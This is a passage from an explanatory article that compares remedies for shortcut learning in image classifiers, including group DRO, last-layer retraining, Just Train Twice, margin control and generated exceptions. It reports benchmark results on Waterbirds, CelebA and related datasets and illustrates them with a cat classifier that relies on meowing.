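With the usual penalty, the networks could fit every training picture, so group DRO had no worst group left to improve. With the strong penalty, they could not fit every picture, and the training method affected which ones they got wrong. Standard training mostly failed on the exceptions, labelling only 35.7 percent of the worst group's training pictures correctly on Waterbirds, while group DRO labelled 97.5 percent correctly. The strong penalty also left the networks less room to memorise, so what they learned about the exceptions worked better on new pictures.

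The rise from 21.3 to 84.6 percent overstates the benefit on Waterbirds, because the strong penalty made standard training much worse. Compared with standard training at the usual penalty, the gain is about 25 points, and average accuracy fell by less than one point.

Sampling equally from all groups during training is much simpler than group DRO and can achieve most of its gain in worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 percent on CelebA, compared with 91.4 and 88.9 percent for group DRO. Their version of group DRO also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant, to give more weight to small groups, which are easier to memorise.

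### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the standard way, then replace only its last layer, which weighs the features. They train the new layer on small balanced datasets, which have the same number of examples from each group. For Waterbirds, each dataset has 532 pictures, 133 from each group. They average the weights learned from ten such datasets and use a penalty that encourages the new layer to ignore most features.

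Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets. These results match group DRO's but required far fewer group labels.

The new layer can only reweigh features that the network already computes, so standard training must have produced a network that could recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background:

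| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the "wrong" background recognised birds well when the background was removed, so it had learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight.

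These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may not have learned much about birds from the Waterbirds pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on joined pictures, such as a digit above a car or truck. A new last layer could still recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the label in 99 percent of the training pictures, but not when it matched in all of them. A few exceptions in training may be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, even if the network hardly uses that feature.

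Reliance on texture is harder to correct by retraining only the last layer. When the last layer of ResNet-50 was retrained on ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles, the network's preference for shape rose from 21 to 34 percent, whereas training the whole network on them raised it to 81 percent. Retraining the last layer also cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0 to 65.1 percent.

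### Training again on the mistakes

If nobody has labelled the groups, a model's errors can help identify the exceptions. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) briefly train one model in the standard way and note which training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on data in which each of those examples appears many times.

The first model has to stop training early, because if it trains long enough to memorise the exceptions, it makes no errors and the list is empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model made 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse with fewer or more.

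"Just Train Twice" trains a classifier, lists the training images it misclassifies, and then trains a second classifier that gives those images more weight. Compared with standard training, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 percent on Waterbirds and from 47.2 to 81.1 percent on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 4.0 and 7.6 points. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1 percent of it. Many of the other images on it were waterbirds on water, which are also fairly rare in the training set. Removing those from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7 percent, so the method works partly by balancing the labels.

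Of the 10,000 animals, the first model would list all 150 exceptions. But if 0.8 percent of the labels were wrong, the rate Guo found in CIFAR-10's test set, it would also list about 79 mislabeled ordinary animals. About a third of the animals used most often to train the second model would then have wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues still needed group labels to choose their method's settings. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and 40.6 percent on CelebA, lower than with well-tuned standard training. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 119 labeled pictures, was enough for the method to do as well as before, but with a twentieth, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0 percent.

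*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) retrains only the last layer of a model, giving more weight to held-back training examples on which the original model has a high loss. This weighting removes the need for a balanced set.

### Evening out the margins

Puli and colleagues traced shortcut learning to the preference of log-loss for ever larger margins. Their remedy, margin control, changes the loss so that it is lowest at a moderate margin. One version adds a penalty on the squared score:

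$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right) + \lambda f(x)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on an example is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises if the model is any more confident in the correct answer.

A model that relies on a shortcut has uneven margins. For example, a classifier that adds or subtracts 4 for sound and 2 for looks gives a meowing cat a margin of 6 and a mute cat a margin of −2. Reducing the weight on sound to zero would give both cats a margin of 2.

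Puli and colleagues study a linear task in which one feature identifies the label perfectly. They prove (Theorem 2) that if there are fewer inputs than training examples, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin must rely on the perfect feature alone. Using the shortcut would make the margins differ between examples that follow it and those that don't, and the remaining inputs, which are random, are too few to cancel the difference.

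The guarantee does not hold for models large enough to memorise individual examples. Such a model could classify ordinary animals by their sound with a margin of 1.2, and each mute cat by its cushion with the same margin. The guarantee also requires a feature that always determines the label, and an animal's appearance does not if some photographs are too dark.

Margin control nevertheless helped in large networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy with settings chosen with and without group labels:

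| | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on the squared score | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |

Another version reached 76.7 percent on CelebA without group labels. Margin control takes no longer than standard training, whereas Just Train Twice took six times as long per pass on Waterbirds.

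These figures are averages of only two runs, and they disagree with those of Liu and colleagues, whose method reached 86.7 percent on Waterbirds. Standard training also did far better on CelebA here than in the earlier studies. Puli and colleagues found that changing the step size and weight penalty of standard training could move worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, so a remedy can look better than it is if researchers compare it with badly tuned standard training. They suggest that large steps keep margins from growing, much as their loss functions do. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also argues for large steps.

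### Generating the missing exceptions

In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) report one of the strongest recent results among methods that use no group labels. They use CLIP to sort each category's training pictures into clusters of similar-looking pictures, and fine-tune an image generator to produce pictures from any cluster. The generator then makes extra training pictures, mostly for the rare clusters, and a balanced set for retraining the classifier's last layer.

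| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Best earlier method without group labels | 88.7% | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

In MetaShift, a collection of cat and dog images, the training cats appear with sofas and beds and the training dogs with benches and bikes. On Waterbirds and CelebA, SAGE comes within about three points of Kirichenko and colleagues' results with real balanced data.

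Most of the gain came from retraining the last layer. The extra training images alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only to 77.5 percent, and images generated without using the clusters lowered it to 70.5 percent.

The method relies on pictures with the same shortcut feature having similar CLIP embeddings. This is likely for a lake behind a bird, but less likely for a hospital's faint imaging pattern. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that a rare cluster may reflect only an unusual pose or lighting. With the original training pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varied from 84.1 to 88.6 percent depending on the number of generated pictures per cluster. Designers without group labels have no direct way to find the best number.

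### When the rare group itself changes

All of these tests draw the exceptions in testing from the same source as the exceptions in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed that. In their version of CelebA, the blond men in the training set wear no glasses and those in the test set all do. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. They compared several methods that use group labels, including PDE, which begins with a balanced set and adds more data in stages. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

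| | CelebA, usual | CelebA, changed | Waterbirds, usual | Waterbirds, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| Last-layer retraining on training pictures | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

Glasses do not hide a person's hair, so the 30-point fall probably happened because the change created a new shortcut. No blond man in the training images wore glasses, so every man with glasses had dark hair. Group DRO balanced hair colour against gender, but its four groups did not discourage the network from using the glasses.

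Group DRO's slight rise on Waterbirds is misleading because the usual version contains wrong labels. With those labels corrected, Group DRO scored 94.1 percent on the usual version, so the change of species lowered its score by about two points.

Jo and colleagues extend group DRO to allow for changes within a group. Before each update, their method shifts each example's features slightly in the direction that raises its loss, and it allows larger shifts for smaller groups. This helped considerably, but their network still lost 18 points on CelebA.

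### Do the benchmarks agree?

A method's rank also depends on the dataset used to test it. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that last-layer retraining, the best on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++. Even the rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

Some disagreement is to be expected, since spurious correlations do not seem to be the main difficulty in NICO++. Bell and colleagues therefore propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

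- Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks do when spurious correlations make them similarly difficult.

ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on backgrounds, met none of the three criteria. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that researchers often use for this purpose, failed the third. Waterbirds and CelebA met all three, although Bell and colleagues object to CelebA because it divides people into two genders by appearance.

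Group DRO and simple ways of rebalancing the data did consistently well across the collections. Designers with a new problem could also pick the method that did best on the benchmark with the most similar $K$, which measures how much the spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty. The method chosen this way beat the one with the best overall average on six of eight datasets, by at most 2.3 points, but did 3.6 points worse on MetaShift. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels.

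Researchers still rely on a few familiar datasets to test methods for removing shortcuts. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, uses Waterbirds, CelebA, a set of coloured digits and a set of online comments. A high score on these datasets is good evidence that a method can suppress a known, visible shortcut, but much weaker evidence that it can suppress one that nobody has thought to label.

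### Does broader pretraining make the remedies unnecessary?

Some evidence suggests that more varied training pictures weaken shortcuts. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of pictures in each of its 100 categories, and another on a version in which some categories were rare. The two networks' heat maps for the same pictures were very similar for common categories but much less so for rare ones. In one example, a network correctly located a fish from a common category but recognised a speedboat from a rare category largely by the ocean around it.

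Wan and colleagues suggest that when a category has only a few pictures, they often share a setting, which makes the setting look like a reliable clue. Their measure is indirect, since a network that has seen few examples of a category may produce a strange heat map simply because it recognises the category badly. But their explanation fits the camera-trap results, where adding pictures from the same places helped little. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, and even an enormous collection will have little variety in its rarest categories.

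CLIP responded similarly to people in the tests with altered textures and shapes, which also suggests that broad pretraining reduces reliance on shortcuts. However, its poor results on American camera-trap pictures are evidence against this.

More direct evidence shows that pretraining is not enough to prevent shortcut learning. The networks in Sagawa et al., Kirichenko et al. and Luo et al. were all pretrained on ImageNet before they learned to rely on the backgrounds in Waterbirds and the link between gender and hair in CelebA. Pretraining gave them useful features, but further training on a narrow dataset still put too much weight on the shortcut.

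Large vision-language models have a related weakness. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reduces their reliance on backgrounds by training them toward some answers and away from others at the same time. One version raises the probability of the right answer for pictures of an object without its background, and lowers the probability that the model reports the object when only the background is visible. The training preserved or improved overall performance in most tests, whereas fine-tuning on SpuriVerse's misleading pictures had made models worse at ordinary questions.

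Broad pretraining makes shortcuts easier to remove, since a few hundred balanced images may be enough to shift a network toward good features it has already learned. Designers still have to find out which features predict the labels in their own data.

### Getting rid of the meow

For the machine with a microphone and a camera, each remedy asks something different of the engineers and leaves different gaps:

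| Remedy | What the engineers would have to do | What the machine might rely on next |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Record for every training animal whether it made a meow-like sound, and keep the model from fitting the data perfectly | A bandage, if most of the mute cats come from a throat clinic |
| Last-layer retraining | Collect 50 animals from each of the four groups and train a new last layer on them | The sofa, if the 100 cats live indoors and the other animals do not |
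| Training again on the mistakes | Stop the first model early, and label a small validation set by sound to choose the settings | Details of wrongly labelled animals |
| Margin control | Change the loss and leave the data as they are | Cushions and other details peculiar to each exception |
| Generated exceptions | Sort the recordings and photographs into clusters, then generate more silent cats | Flaws that appear only in the generated photographs |
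| Unlearning | Pair meows with photographs of empty rooms and train the machine not to answer "cat" | Purring, or another sound that the pairs leave out |
| Removing the microphone | Unplug it and retrain on photographs alone | The sofa, or anything else that usually appears with cats |

Last-layer retraining works only if the part of the network that processes camera images has already learned what cats look like. If relying on the meow left the network with too little training error for that part to learn from, the engineers would first have to train that part on photographs alone.

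Unplugging the microphone is the only one of these changes certain to stop the classifier from relying on meows. But it is also the least general, because designers can rarely remove a background or a hospital's imaging pattern so cleanly. It also gives up the sound even where it would help, such as when a photograph is dark.

The bandage shows why balancing one feature may not be enough. Suppose the engineers add several hundred mute cats from the clinic, all with bandaged throats. Sound now separates cats from other animals less well, but among silent animals a bandage identifies a cat almost perfectly. Group DRO would not remove that rule, because it works for both silent cats and other silent animals in the training data. The classifier would still label an unbandaged cat that was mute from birth "not a cat".

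*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, cites evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others. The engineers could add the bandage to their list of features to balance, but every yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. Ten such features and the label make 2,048 groups, so spreading the 10,000 animals evenly would put about five in each. It would be more practical to collect mute cats from many homes and clinics, with different causes of muteness, so that no single feature is common to all of them.
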